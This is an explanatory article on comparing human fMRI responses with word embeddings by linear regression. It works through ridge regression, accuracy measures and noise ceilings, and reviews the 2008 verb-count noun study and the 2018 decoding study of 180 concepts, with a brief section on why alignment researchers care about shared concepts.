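# Regressing fMRI responses onto word embeddings: what it shows about shared concepts in brains and language models

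## How the test works and what it might show

Regressing fMRI responses onto word embeddings is a method for comparing how human brains and language models represent the meanings of words. Researchers scan volunteers who are reading words or looking at pictures. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researchers fit a linear formula that converts the brain data for each word into its embedding, or the reverse. They then test the formula on words not used to fit it. Since a well-known 2008 study of nouns, such formulas have regularly predicted new words better than chance.

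A linear formula can predict fMRI responses from word embeddings for several reasons. People often take its success as a sign that brains and language models organise concepts alike. They may be right, but there are other possible reasons, some of them less interesting. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what goes into the regression and how researchers score its predictions.

### What an fMRI response is

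Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, they use more oxygen, but blood flow rises by more than they need, so the patch ends up with more oxygen than before. Blood with oxygen and blood without it differ magnetically, and the scanner detects this difference as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The signal changes only slightly. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic for *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*. Where the signal rose, blood flow increased by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, but the signal itself increased by only 0.37%. The response is also slow. It peaks four to six seconds after the neurons act and lasts more than ten seconds, by which time a reader has moved on by a couple of sentences.

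The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes a few millimetres wide, and gives one reading for each. Estimates of how many neurons a voxel holds vary widely. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* gives a figure of about a million brain cells, while *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* gives about 40,000 neurons for a 3 mm voxel in the primary visual cortex. Hundreds of thousands is a reasonable working figure. Olman (2023), in *What multiplexing means for the interpretation of functional MRI data*, points out that even a half-millimetre voxel mixes incoming sensory signals with feedback from elsewhere in the brain, so no region has a single response.

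*Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, a review of fMRI methods, reports that the fMRI signal tracks the input arriving at synapses more closely than it tracks neurons' firing. Epp and colleagues found that in about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal. A regression can handle this by giving a voxel a negative weight, and it loses nothing as long as the voxel behaves the same way each time. But the mismatch is a serious problem for anyone who concludes from the fitted weights that neurons in some spot work harder for animals.

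A word experiment has to reduce the fMRI response to one number per voxel per word. In *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) showed each word for three seconds with a two-second gap, repeated it several times because single readings are noisy, and combined the repeats into one image per word of roughly 50,000 voxels. The words of a spoken story can't be spaced out like that. For running speech or film, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to copy each feature of the stimulus at delays of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds and fit a separate weight to every copy.

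### What a word embedding is

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. Embeddings rely on the idea that words with similar meanings appear near similar words, so a program that counts or predicts a word's neighbors will give *doctor* and *nurse* similar vectors. Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used methods, both produce vectors of about 300 numbers from texts containing tens of billions of words. As Pereira and colleagues explain, word2vec adjusts its vectors until the average vector of the surrounding words predicts the word in the middle, whereas GloVe uses a table of how often each pair of words occurs together.

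These embeddings are static, so *bank* has the same list of numbers whether it means the side of a river or a place that holds money. The language models behind today's chatbots instead compute contextual embeddings. Each occurrence of a word gets its own list, which depends on the surrounding text, and each layer of the model computes a different one. Neuroscientists started with static embeddings and switched to contextual ones after these proved better at predicting brain responses, as *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) recounts. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) notes that contextual embeddings work well because they capture many aspects of language at once, which also makes a good prediction from them hard to interpret.

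Directions in an embedding space often correspond to properties a person could name, though the individual numbers in an embedding seldom do. A direction along which some property increases, such as being alive, is called a concept direction. One way to look for this direction is to average the vectors of a hundred animals, average those of a hundred tools, and subtract the tool average from the animal average. Multiplying any new word's vector by the result, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the word's position along that direction. The direction might track being alive, but it could equally track having fur or moving around, since animals differ from tools in those ways as well.

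### Fitting the map

The regression can run in either direction. An encoding model predicts brain responses from embeddings, with one regression per voxel, and produces a brain map showing which voxels' responses the embeddings can predict. Papers that use the word "encoding" without explaining it mean this direction, as the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) does. A decoding model predicts embeddings from brain responses, with one regression per embedding dimension. It produces a vector, which a researcher can compare with the whole vocabulary or turn into a word cloud.

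Take decoding. Put the brain images into a table X, with a row for each word and a column for each voxel, and let z be the values those words have on one embedding dimension. The regression has to find a weight for every voxel, collected in a list b, such that Xb comes close to z. Ridge regression picks the b that minimises

‖Xb − z‖² + λ‖b‖²

The left-hand term adds up the squared errors. The right-hand term adds up the squared weights and multiplies them by λ, a number that sets how heavily large weights count against a solution. (Researchers also fit a constant, which drops out if every column averages zero.) Setting the derivative to zero gives (X′X + λI)b = X′z, and so

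b = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′z

where X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix.

The penalty is needed because brain data have far more columns (voxels) than rows (words). Pereira and colleagues fitted 5,000 voxels to 170 words at a time. Infinitely many choices of b then reproduce the 170 words exactly, most of them by fitting noise, and X′X has no inverse. Adding λI makes the matrix invertible and gives a single solution. Encoding, which predicts voxels from model features, has the same problem. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the same formula to each voxel with roughly 78,000 model features per stimulus.

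A case small enough to do by hand has two voxels, four words and one embedding dimension:

| Word | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Embedding value |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| cat | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| hammer | −1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| saw | −1 | −1 | −1.2 |

Voxel 1 separates animals from tools, and voxel 2 responds to some other difference between the words. X′X has 4s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and X′z is (4, 0.8). Without a penalty, the weights are 4/4 = 1 and 0.8/4 = 0.2, and they reproduce the embedding values exactly. With λ = 1, they are 4/5 = 0.8 and 0.8/5 = 0.16. The predictions for the four words are then slightly off (0.96 for dog instead of 1.2), but the squared error plus the penalty is 0.83, compared with 1.04 for the exact fit. Both weights shrink by a fifth here because the two voxels vary equally and independently. In real data, the penalty most strongly shrinks the weights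 on patterns of activity that vary little from word to word, which are the most likely to be noise.

The same four words can also be used to fit a model in the other direction, from embedding to brain, without the penalty. The embedding value then explains 96% of the variance in voxel 1 but only 4% in voxel 2, where activity is high for dog and hammer and low for cat and saw. The perfect decoding fit did not reveal this difference, because a decoding model can give a small weight to any activity that does not help. An embedding can therefore be decoded perfectly from a brain region whose activity mostly reflects something else.

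In practice, researchers try a range of values for λ and keep the one that predicts best on data set aside for this purpose. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) chooses λ separately for each voxel. It cites earlier findings that different kinds of penalty perform about equally well when λ is chosen this way, so the choice of ridge in particular matters little.

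### Scoring the predictions

A regression with thousands of weights will fit the words it was built from, so it has to be tested on other words. In cross-validation, researchers divide the words into groups, fit the regression on all groups but one, predict the remaining group, and repeat until every group has been predicted. Pereira and colleagues left out ten words at a time. They also chose their 5,000 voxels and computed their averages from the training words alone, since using the test words in either step can leak information about the answer. A held-out concept is a word whose brain data was not used in the fitting, but it may be similar to words that were. *Horse* may be new to the regression when *dog* and *cat* are not, and much of the success of these tests comes from interpolating between similar words.

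Suppose a horse produces the voxel pattern (0.9, 0.5) and a chisel produces (−0.8, 0.2). With the ridge weights, the decoding model predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.80 for the horse and 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.16 × 0.2 ≈ −0.61 for the chisel. Suppose their real embedding values are 1.1 and −0.9. The errors total 0.59 (0.30 + 0.29) when each prediction is matched with its own word, and 3.41 (1.70 + 1.71) when the two are swapped. The correct matching has the smaller error, so the pair counts as a success.

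Pairwise accuracy is the share of such pairs that are matched correctly, and chance is 50%. With real vectors of 300 numbers, researchers usually compare correlations instead of distances. A high score doesn't require precise predictions. Both predictions above fall short of the real values, but the pair still counts as correct. A decoding model that can identify only a word's category can also score well. If the words fall into two equal categories, about half the pairs contain words from different categories, and the model matches these correctly. It guesses on the rest and gets half of them right, for a score of about 75%. With ten equal categories, it would score about 95%. The number of pairs can also overstate the evidence, because 180 words make 16,110 pairs but each word appears in 179 of them.

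Rank accuracy measures how high the correct word comes when all the candidates are ranked by how close their vectors are to the decoded one. It runs from 0 at the bottom of the list to 1 at the top, with chance at 0.5. Even a rank accuracy of 0.75 puts the correct word at about 46th place on average among 180 candidates. Top-k retrieval is stricter because it counts only the words whose real vector is among the k closest to the decoded one. With 180 candidates, chance is 5.6% for the top 10 and about half a percent for the top 1. A decoding model whose vectors are only roughly right can do well on pairwise and rank accuracy and still rarely identify the exact word.

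Researchers usually score encoding models differently, by the correlation between predicted and measured responses or the share of variance explained, and noise in the data strongly affects these scores. A voxel's response to the same word varies between showings, and a model that makes one prediction per word cannot predict this variation. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach despite it. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) computes the ceiling as S²/(S² + N), where S² is the variance that repeats across showings and N is the noise variance, adjusted for the number of showings.

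Suppose the variance of the repeatable signal, S², is 1 and the noise variance on a single showing is 3, so the ceiling is 0.25. Averaging six showings cuts the noise variance to 0.5 and raises the ceiling to 0.67. The same model, capturing 80% of the repeatable signal, would then explain 20% of the variance in the single showings and 53% in the averages. Raw scores from two experiments are therefore hard to compare, and a high score reported as a fraction of the ceiling may correspond to quite a small raw score. Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend estimating what share of each voxel's variance is repeatable before fitting any model. If that share is close to zero, no model will predict the voxel.

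### Three claims a success might support

The weakest claim is that the two systems share information, meaning that a linear map can recover from one system some of what the other represents. A good score shows this directly. As Dupré la Tour and colleagues put it, "some information represented in the features is also encoded in the brain". *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) goes further by defining a "representation" as linearly readable information, so a good encoding score is already evidence of similar representations. This definition is fine, but a reader with a richer idea of representation will conclude more than the experiment supports.

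Embeddings and brain responses can share information without encoding it in the same format. According to *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, successful encoding shows that the relevant information is linearly accessible, but not which components of the embedding carry it. Research on vision faces the same problem. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) observes that models with the same architecture and training data tend to predict cortical responses about equally well, but may capture different aspects of those responses, since each regression draws on many model units. Restricting how many units the regression could use revealed differences between the models. In the visual area V2, they differed mainly in how much their few best units could predict.

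Shared geometry is a stronger claim than shared information. It means that items close together or far apart in one system are also close together or far apart in the other. The four-word example shows that two systems can share information without sharing geometry. The unpenalised map from voxels to embedding was perfect. But in the voxel data, dog is 2 units from both cat and hammer, while in the embedding it is 0.4 from cat and 2.0 from hammer. Across all six pairs of words, the two sets of distances correlate at only about 0.48. The map could still be perfect because the regression scaled down voxel 2.

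Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the standard test of shared geometry, lists the distances between all pairs of items in each system and correlates the two lists. As *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) explains, RSA compares the relations among items rather than the features themselves, so a brain and a model need no features in common. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) contrasts regression, which estimates weights to bring the features as close as possible to the responses, with conventional RSA, which leaves the geometry unchanged. This makes shared geometry harder to achieve than a good regression fit, but it is still not very hard if the items fall into obvious groups. For example, ten animals and ten tools will give a decent correlation in any two systems that separate animals from tools.

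The two claims are mathematically linked. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular similarity measures amount to the average agreement between what can be linearly decoded from each system, taken over every possible quantity one might decode. A regression onto one embedding dimension tests only one such quantity. Two systems can more easily agree on a few quantities than on average across all of them, and a high average does not determine how well they agree on any particular one.

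The claim of shared directions is the strongest of the three. It requires the same property to correspond to a matching direction in both systems, not just to a mixture of other signals that a regression can recover. Suppose a decoding model predicts how alive things are by combining brain activity that really concerns faces, softness and movement. It will be right about dogs and hammers but probably wrong about trees. The test words may well include no trees, in which case the score will be the same as if the brain had a direction for being alive.

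Matching distances cannot settle the matter either. Rotating the example's voxel patterns by 45 degrees leaves every distance unchanged, and a fitted linear map also compensates for the rotation. Before the rotation, voxel 1 alone separated animals from tools. Afterwards, one axis has dog at one end, saw at the other, and both cat and hammer in the middle, so separating animals from tools requires both axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) ranks the measures similarly, calling agreement under linear regression "weak" alignment and agreement between the systems' own privileged axes "strong" alignment, and examines where RSA fits. It also proves that weak and strong alignment coincide for an idealised, "canonicalised" version of RSA, so the distinction may disappear under the right conditions. It is unclear whether noisy voxels, each a blend of hundreds of thousands of neurons, come close to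 meeting those conditions.

Two systems can share directions without sharing distances. For example, both might have a direction for being alive and a direction for size, but size might be spread ten times as wide in one of them. Shared directions is still the most demanding claim, because it has to hold for each property separately. Researchers have begun to test it with tools such as sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of thousands.

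### Why alignment researchers are interested

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that do what people intend. People's intentions concern things like trees, friends and promises, but engineers don't write these concepts into a language model. Any counterparts it has are somewhere in its activations. If human concepts are identifiable directions in those activations, engineers can look for them, check which ones the model is using, and perhaps aim its training at what people intend. If the model's concepts differ from human ones, someone first has to work out how the two correspond.

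The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to hope for the easier case. It is the claim that most of the world can be summarized briefly, that these summaries are largely the concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of minds will arrive at them. For example, the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas are enough to predict what it will do to the rest of an engine, without the positions of individual molecules. Agreement between brains and language models is evidence for the hypothesis because the two are built so differently. The evidence is weaker because language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up human concepts from it even if other minds would not form the same concepts from the world.

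A related idea in machine learning is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states it, networks grow more alike as they get larger, even across text and images, which suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to people by treating images, text and brain activity as three projections of one underlying world. It argues that if this is right, whatever makes models converge on each other should also bring them closer to brains. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) leaves out the models and looks for a geometry common to different people's brains, arguing that comparing brains through a model imposes the model's geometry on them.

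The evidence for convergence among models has weakened this year. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reviews work by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected the usual similarity scores for chance. The correction removed much of the apparent growth in similarity with model size. Larger models still matched each other better on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, so the geometry they share is fairly loose. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained ones, with random weights, were more alike (0.86 on a common similarity score) than trained ones (0.61). Architecture alone can evidently produce a high similarity score, without any learning about the world.

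Even someone who accepts the general picture can doubt that it helps with alignment. Many kinds of mind might form a concept like *tree*, which depends mostly on trees, but *justice* probably also depends on human social instincts and history, which a different mind would have no particular reason to share. A rough fit across a whole vocabulary is also very weak evidence about any one concept that matters. In a test with 180 words, a single word takes part in about 1.1% of the pairs, so a decoding model that performed at chance on that word and perfectly on all the others would score 99.4%. Real scores are much lower, which leaves room for many such failures. A sceptic who cares about deception or consent would want a test of that specific concept, and a fit close enough that the brain's version could replace the language model's without changing how the language model works.

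## Predicting brain images of unseen nouns from word counts (2008)

In *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008) made word embeddings by counting, without a neural network. They represented each noun by how often it appears near each of 25 verbs. They then fitted an encoding model to predict brain images from those 25 numbers, and used it to predict images for nouns it had no brain data for.

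### From verb counts to a brain image

Nine college-age volunteers in an fMRI scanner viewed 60 nouns, each with a line drawing of the thing it names. There were five nouns from each of 12 categories. Four categories were natural (animals, insects, vegetables and body parts), and the other eight were things people make, such as tools, clothing, vehicles and buildings. The volunteers saw each noun six times and had to think about the thing's properties. The researchers averaged the six responses into one image per noun, then subtracted the average of all 60 images, which left only the ways each noun's image differed from the rest.

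Mitchell and colleagues picked the verbs by hand. Most describe sensing, moving or handling things (*see*, *taste*, *push*, *ride*, *wear*, *break*), because the team suspected that the brain represents concrete nouns partly in sensory and motor terms. In a trillion words of text, they counted how often each noun occurs with each verb, including verb forms like *tastes* and *tasted*. They left out the past tense of *see* because *saw* was one of the 60 nouns. They then scaled each noun's 25 counts so that their squares add up to 1.

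The predicted activity of voxel v for word w is a weighted sum:

y_v(w) = c_v1 f_1(w) + c_v2 f_2(w) + … + c_v25 f_25(w)

Here f_i(w) is the word's scaled count for verb i, and c_vi is the weight that the regression learns for that verb at voxel v. The weights for one verb across all voxels form a brain image, and the predicted image for a noun is the sum of the 25 verb images, each multiplied by the noun's scaled count for that verb. For *celery*, the count is 0.84 for *eat*, 0.35 for *taste* and 0.32 for *fill*. The squares of these three counts add up to 0.93, out of a total of 1 for all 25, so the other 22 counts are all small and the predicted image comes largely from these three verbs. With 58 training nouns and 25 weights per voxel, ordinary regression has a single solution, so the team did not need ridge regression.

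### Matching two nouns to two images

To test the model, Mitchell and colleagues left out two nouns, fitted the weights on the other 58, and predicted images for the missing two. They repeated this for all 1,770 possible pairs. They compared predicted and real images using only the 500 voxels that responded most consistently across the six showings. Their measure was cosine similarity, which reflects how closely two patterns match in shape, regardless of their overall strength. A pair counted as correct if the two similarities had a higher sum when each predicted image was matched with the real image for the same noun than when the matches were swapped. Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023), in *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, credit the study with introducing this test, known as pairwise accuracy, which many later experiments adopted.

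The mean accuracy was 77%, and individual participants ranged from 68% to 85%. All nine scored significantly above chance, which for a single participant required at least 62%. Much of the variation between people probably came from noise, as accuracy tended to be higher for those who moved their heads less (the correlation between head motion and accuracy was −0.66).

Adding up the two similarities makes the test a little easier than it sounds. A pair can count as correct even if one prediction is closer to the wrong image, as long as the other matches its own image by a wide enough margin. Levy and Bullinaria (2012), in *Using Enriched Semantic Representations in Predictions of Human Brain Activity*, reproduced the 77% and then scored each noun separately, which lowered the mean to 71%.

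### How much of the success is telling categories apart

Only 120 of the 1,770 pairs contain two nouns from the same category, such as *celery* and *corn*. A model that perfectly distinguished the 12 categories, but not the nouns within them, would therefore score about 97%, so a score of 77% could come from category information alone.

On the 120 within-category pairs, mean accuracy dropped to 62%. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this is still above chance on average, but six of the nine participants scored 61% or less, and one scored 52%. With so few pairs, a single participant would also need to score higher than the usual threshold of 62% to be convincing. These results are weak evidence that the predictions capture differences between nouns in the same category.

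A later reanalysis points to a strong role for categories. In *Limiting Factors for Mapping Corpus-Based Semantic Representations to Brain Activity*, Bullinaria and Levy (2013) swapped embeddings between whole categories, so that all five vegetables might get the vectors of five vehicles, and refitted the model. On pairs of nouns from different categories, it scored 80%, against 81% with the genuine verb counts. Random vectors also scored 81% if they fell into 12 clusters that matched the categories. On pairs from the same category, the model scored at chance with both the swapped and the clustered random vectors.

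This works because the regression only needs vectors that show which nouns belong together. If every vegetable has a similar vector, the regression can learn the typical brain image for vegetables from those in the training set, usually four, and predict it for a held-out one, even if the vector has nothing to do with vegetables. So most of the 77% could come from brains and texts grouping these nouns in the same way, which is fairly coarse shared information.

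Mitchell and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In another test, they removed every noun in either held-out noun's category before fitting. To tell *celery* from *airplane*, for example, the model trained on 50 nouns that included no vegetables or vehicles. Accuracy fell only to 70%. A model that had learned only category averages should score at chance on this test, and Bullinaria and Levy confirmed this with artificial brain data that contained only category structure. The verb counts must therefore capture something that carries over from one category to another.

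A regression that had learned only size could get this pair right, since celery is small, an airplane is large, and the 50 remaining nouns include many small and large things. Still, this result is the study's best evidence that text and brain share more than categories, because it requires the relations between categories to be at least partly alike in both.

In the last test, the researchers fitted the model on 59 nouns, predicted an image for the held-out noun and for 1,000 other common words, and ranked all 1,001 predictions by similarity to the held-out noun's real image. The mean rank accuracy was 0.72, so on average about 280 wrong words ranked above the right one.

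### The brain image for "eat"

The image for the verb *eat* shows strong activity in the right pars opercularis, a region at the side of the frontal lobe that other researchers have linked to taste. The image for *push* shows activity in the right postcentral gyrus, which is associated with planning movements, and the image for *run* shows activity in a part of the temporal lobe associated with seeing bodies move. The regression had no information about what any of these regions do. Mitchell and colleagues fitted the regression separately for each of the nine participants, and the images averaged over all nine look much like the first participant's.

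This was an early attempt to find a neural counterpart for one semantic feature, and it bears more directly on the question of shared directions than the accuracy scores do. It shows that, among these nouns, those that often occur with *eat* tend to go with more activity in a taste-related region, in more than one person. Carnegie Mellon University, where most of the team worked, made a stronger claim when it announced the study, saying the team believed it had identified some of the "basic building blocks" involved.

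The evidence doesn't go that far. The obvious foods among the 60 nouns are the five vegetables, so the *eat* image may be largely an image of whatever distinguishes vegetables, including how they look in line drawings. The counts also don't distinguish things people eat, such as celery, from things that eat, such as dogs. And *eat* and *taste* presumably occur with many of the same nouns. When two features are correlated, a regression can divide the weight between them in many ways that fit almost equally well, and noise strongly affects which division results.

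Choosing matches after seeing the images is also a problem, because each verb's image has activity in several regions, and with 25 verbs some images are bound to include a region that suits the verb. The images for *touch* and *listen* had suitable regions in the first participant but not in all nine. Many images also included frontal regions with no direct sensory or motor role, which led Mitchell and colleagues to conclude that the brain represents meaning only partly in sensory and motor areas.

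The accuracy tests score all 25 images together, so they can't show whether the *eat* image alone separates foods from non-foods. A test of that would use new foods and non-foods from unfamiliar categories and check, for example, whether the *eat* image separates bread and soup from soap.

Just, Cherkassky and colleagues (2010), in *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation*, used nouns without drawings and applied factor analysis to the brain responses themselves. This method looks for a few underlying patterns that account for many correlated measurements. They found three main factors, each with three or four locations in the brain, and labelled them manipulation, shelter and eating. Eating appeared again, which is encouraging because this analysis did not use verb counts. But the researchers chose the labels, and the factors depend on the nouns, so a list with nothing edible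 on it would be unlikely to produce an eating factor.

### From a brain image to a word

*Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) used the same brain data to fit a model in the reverse direction, decoding a word's features from brain images. It then looked up the word whose features were closest to the decoded ones. The aim was zero-shot learning, which means recognising a class without any training examples of it.

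They argue that this is possible because features are much easier to collect than brain scans. Nobody can scan a person reading every word in English, but a table of features for every word is feasible. Scans of a few dozen words may be enough to learn how brain activity relates to each feature. Features decoded from a new scan can then be matched to words in the table. If they include fur and a tail, *dog* is a good guess even if no one in the scanner ever saw the word. Speech recognition systems similarly build words from a small set of sounds.

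The first step now has 500 voxels as predictors and only 58 training nouns, so it needs ridge regression. Palatucci and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights for each feature and chose the size of the penalty by cross-validation.

They also worked out when such a method should succeed, assuming yes-or-no features that the system learns separately. With p features, the probability of naming a new word correctly is

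(1 − δ)^p · B · (1 − γ)

The first factor is the probability that all p feature detectors reach the accuracy they need. B is the probability that detectors this accurate make few enough mistakes on the new word, and 1 − γ is the probability that no other word is then closer. The farther a word is from its nearest neighbours in the table, the more features the detectors can get wrong before another word becomes closer.

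Their illustration shows the limits of this. It describes animals by five questions: whether they are furry, have a tail, breathe underwater, eat meat and move slowly. A dog and a cat both get yes, yes, no, yes, no, so the table cannot be used to tell them apart, however good the brain scanner is. The proof therefore has to assume that every word has a unique set of features.

Palatucci and colleagues tried two real tables. One listed how often each noun occurs with 5,000 common words. The other held answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people recruited online gave to 218 questions such as "is it manmade?" and "can you hold it?" The text counts gave 69.7% accuracy and the human ratings 80.9%. Both scores were computed by treating each brain image separately, so the comparable 2008 figure is 71%, not 77%. The higher score came from people's answers about the nouns, so it isn't evidence about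 anything learned from text.

With the human ratings, the decoding model could distinguish a bear from a dog partly because it predicted different answers to "do you see it daily?" and "can you hold it?". Picking the exact word from a long list was much harder. Among 941 nouns, it chose the right one in 26 of 540 attempts, when chance would give less than one. Among only the 60 scanned nouns, it was right 12 times, when chance would give 9. The shorter list was probably harder because the 59 wrong options were all training words, and the predictions lean towards those. Many errors on the long list were sensible. For one participant's brain image for celery, the top guesses were *beet*, *artichoke*, *grape* and *cabbage*, with *celery* fifth. Pereira and colleagues later used the same steps, from brain image to vector to word, with 180 concepts.

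### Better word vectors, same brain data

Mitchell and colleagues compared their 25 verbs with 115 sets of 25 words drawn at random from the common vocabulary. The random sets averaged 60% accuracy, and the best reached 68%. The team took the verbs' higher accuracy as support for the idea that sensory and motor features partly underlie the brain's representation of nouns. But the verbs may have done better simply because *eat*, *wear*, *drive* and *enter* are very good at separating vegetables, clothing, vehicles and buildings.

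General-purpose vectors did better without any such selection. Levy and Bullinaria measured how much more often each noun occurs next to each of 10,000 words than chance would predict. They used ridge regression for every row below except the last.

| Test | 25 verbs, Mitchell and colleagues | 10,000 words, Levy and Bullinaria |
|---|---|---|
| Any two nouns | 77% | 85% |
| Both nouns' categories absent from training | 70% | 79% |
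| Two nouns from the same category | 62% | 62% |
| Rank accuracy among 1,001 words | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The richer vectors helped everywhere except within categories. Neural networks didn't change the overall results much. Branco, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Probing of Lexical Semantics Theories for Cognitive Plausibility and Technological Usefulness*, got 77.8% with word2vec, 78.6% with GloVe and 78.0% with BERT, an early contextual language model. A version of word2vec that uses grammatical relations instead of neighbouring words did best, at 82.8%. Vectors built from people's free associations (what comes to mind when they hear *kite*, for instance) reached 81.2%.

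The ranking also depends on whether the vectors are used to predict brain images or are predicted from them. In *Experiential, Distributional and Dependency-based Word Embeddings have Complementary Roles*, Abnar, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) tested eight kinds of vector on the 60 nouns. The grammatical version of word2vec was the best overall at predicting brain images, but GloVe was the easiest to recover from them. The best kind of vector also varied between participants, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one kind is more brain-like.

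Bullinaria and Levy think the brain data are the main obstacle. When they clustered the 60 nouns by computer, the clusters matched the real categories far better for text vectors than for brain images (0.83 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect). This doesn't show that the vectors capture finer distinctions equally well, so they also simulated brain data by adding noise to vectors derived from the text. Even without noise, a model trained on 60 nouns got only about 70% of the individual within-category matches right. As the training set grew to several hundred words, the score became nearly perfect without noise but levelled off at about 65% with a realistic amount of noise.

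## Decoding 180 concepts into an embedding space (2018)

The 60 nouns in the 2008 study all named things a person can draw. Pereira and colleagues wanted a decoding model that would also work for words like *ignorance* and *deceive*, and for whole sentences on any topic. They scanned people thinking about 180 words chosen to cover most of the English vocabulary, and fitted a map from the brain responses to GloVe vectors. They then applied the map to sentences about subjects as varied as accordions and bone fractures.

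### Choosing the words

A scanning session can cover a few hundred words at most, but the regression doesn't need the whole vocabulary. It learns to predict each embedding dimension separately, so in principle it needs only enough training words with high and low values on each dimension to predict the vector of any other word.

To find such words, the team took the GloVe vectors of 29,805 words and calculated how similar each word was to every other. They then used spectral clustering to sort the words into 200 clusters, grouping words with similar patterns of similarity to the rest of the vocabulary. These clusters were easier to interpret than those from clustering the vectors directly, and most were easy to name, such as dwellings, virtues or ways of speaking. The team dropped 20 clusters, mostly of very rare or very common words, and picked one typical word by hand from each of the other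 180. The final list has 128 nouns, 22 verbs, 29 adjectives and adverbs, and one function word.

They also checked how well these words covered the embedding. For each of the 300 dimensions, they counted the words whose absolute value on that dimension was in the top 10% of the vocabulary. The lowest count was 5 and the median was 16. Five strong examples are few when the brain data are noisy, and the team did find that some dimensions were easier to decode than others.

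### From a brain image to a vector

Sixteen people each spent three two-hour sessions in the scanner, one for each way of presenting the words. In the sentence format, the word appeared in bold in a different sentence each time, such as "The bird flew around the cage." In the picture format, it appeared with a different picture each time. In the word-cloud format, five words from its cluster surrounded it (*nest*, *flock*, *beak*, *winged* and *mating* for *bird*). Participants had to think about what the word meant in that context. Most words have several meanings, and the context was meant to show which one to think of.

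Participants also read words other than the target. About 93% of the sentences contained another typical word from the same cluster, and the word clouds consisted of such words. Since GloVe gives these words similar vectors, a brain response to *nest* could help the model decode *bird*.

The team combined the four to six showings of each word into one brain image per format, and for some tests averaged the three formats as well. They then left out 10 words and trained on the other 170, repeating this 18 times so that every word was left out once. Each round had three steps:

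1. Choose 5,000 of the roughly 50,000 voxels. The team tested how well each voxel, together with its 26 immediate neighbours, could predict each embedding dimension for the training words. They scored the voxel by its best dimension and kept the top 5,000.
2. Fit 300 ridge regressions from these voxels, one for each dimension, each with its own penalty.
3. Apply all 300 to the brain image of each left-out word, which gives a decoded vector of 300 numbers.

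For every pair of words, they correlated each of the two decoded vectors with each of the two real ones. A pair counted as correct if the highest of the four correlations was between a decoded vector and the real vector for the same word.

| Brain images used | Mean pairwise accuracy | Participants significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three formats | 77% | 16 of 16 |
| Pictures | 73% | 16 of 16 |
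| Sentences | 69% | 10 of 16 |
| Word clouds | 64% | 7 of 16 |

The significance test was strict because it treated the data as only 180 independent results, one per word, and corrected for the number of participants and experiments. The participants who missed the threshold may therefore have had some decodable signal too.

The 77% equals the 2008 figure, but the two scores are hard to compare because Mitchell and colleagues predicted brain images, not vectors, and used a different matching rule. Their nouns also came in groups of five from the same category, whereas each of the 180 words comes from its own cluster. Some of the 180 are still closely related, such as *beer*, *dinner*, *dessert*, *seafood* and *sugar*.

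Mean rank accuracy was 0.74. The scores are good evidence that the method extends beyond concrete nouns. However, a model that could only sort the words perfectly into two equal groups, such as concrete and abstract, would do about as well on both measures, so the scores don't show how finely the method distinguishes concepts. Identifying the exact word is a much harder task.

### From single words to new sentences

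The next test used sentences that participants read one at a time. Eight of the 16 people read 384 sentences, from 96 short passages on 24 topics. Six read 243 others, from 72 passages on 24 different topics. The project's funder supplied this second set. The team scanned people reading it only after handing over the finished decoding model, so they could not have adjusted the model to fit those sentences.

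They trained the model on all 180 words, using the average of the three formats, and applied it unchanged to the sentences. They computed the real vector of each sentence by averaging the GloVe vectors of its content words.

| Pair of sentences | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| From different topics | 81% | 85% |
| From different passages on one topic | 70% | 75% |
| From the same passage | 68% | 70% |

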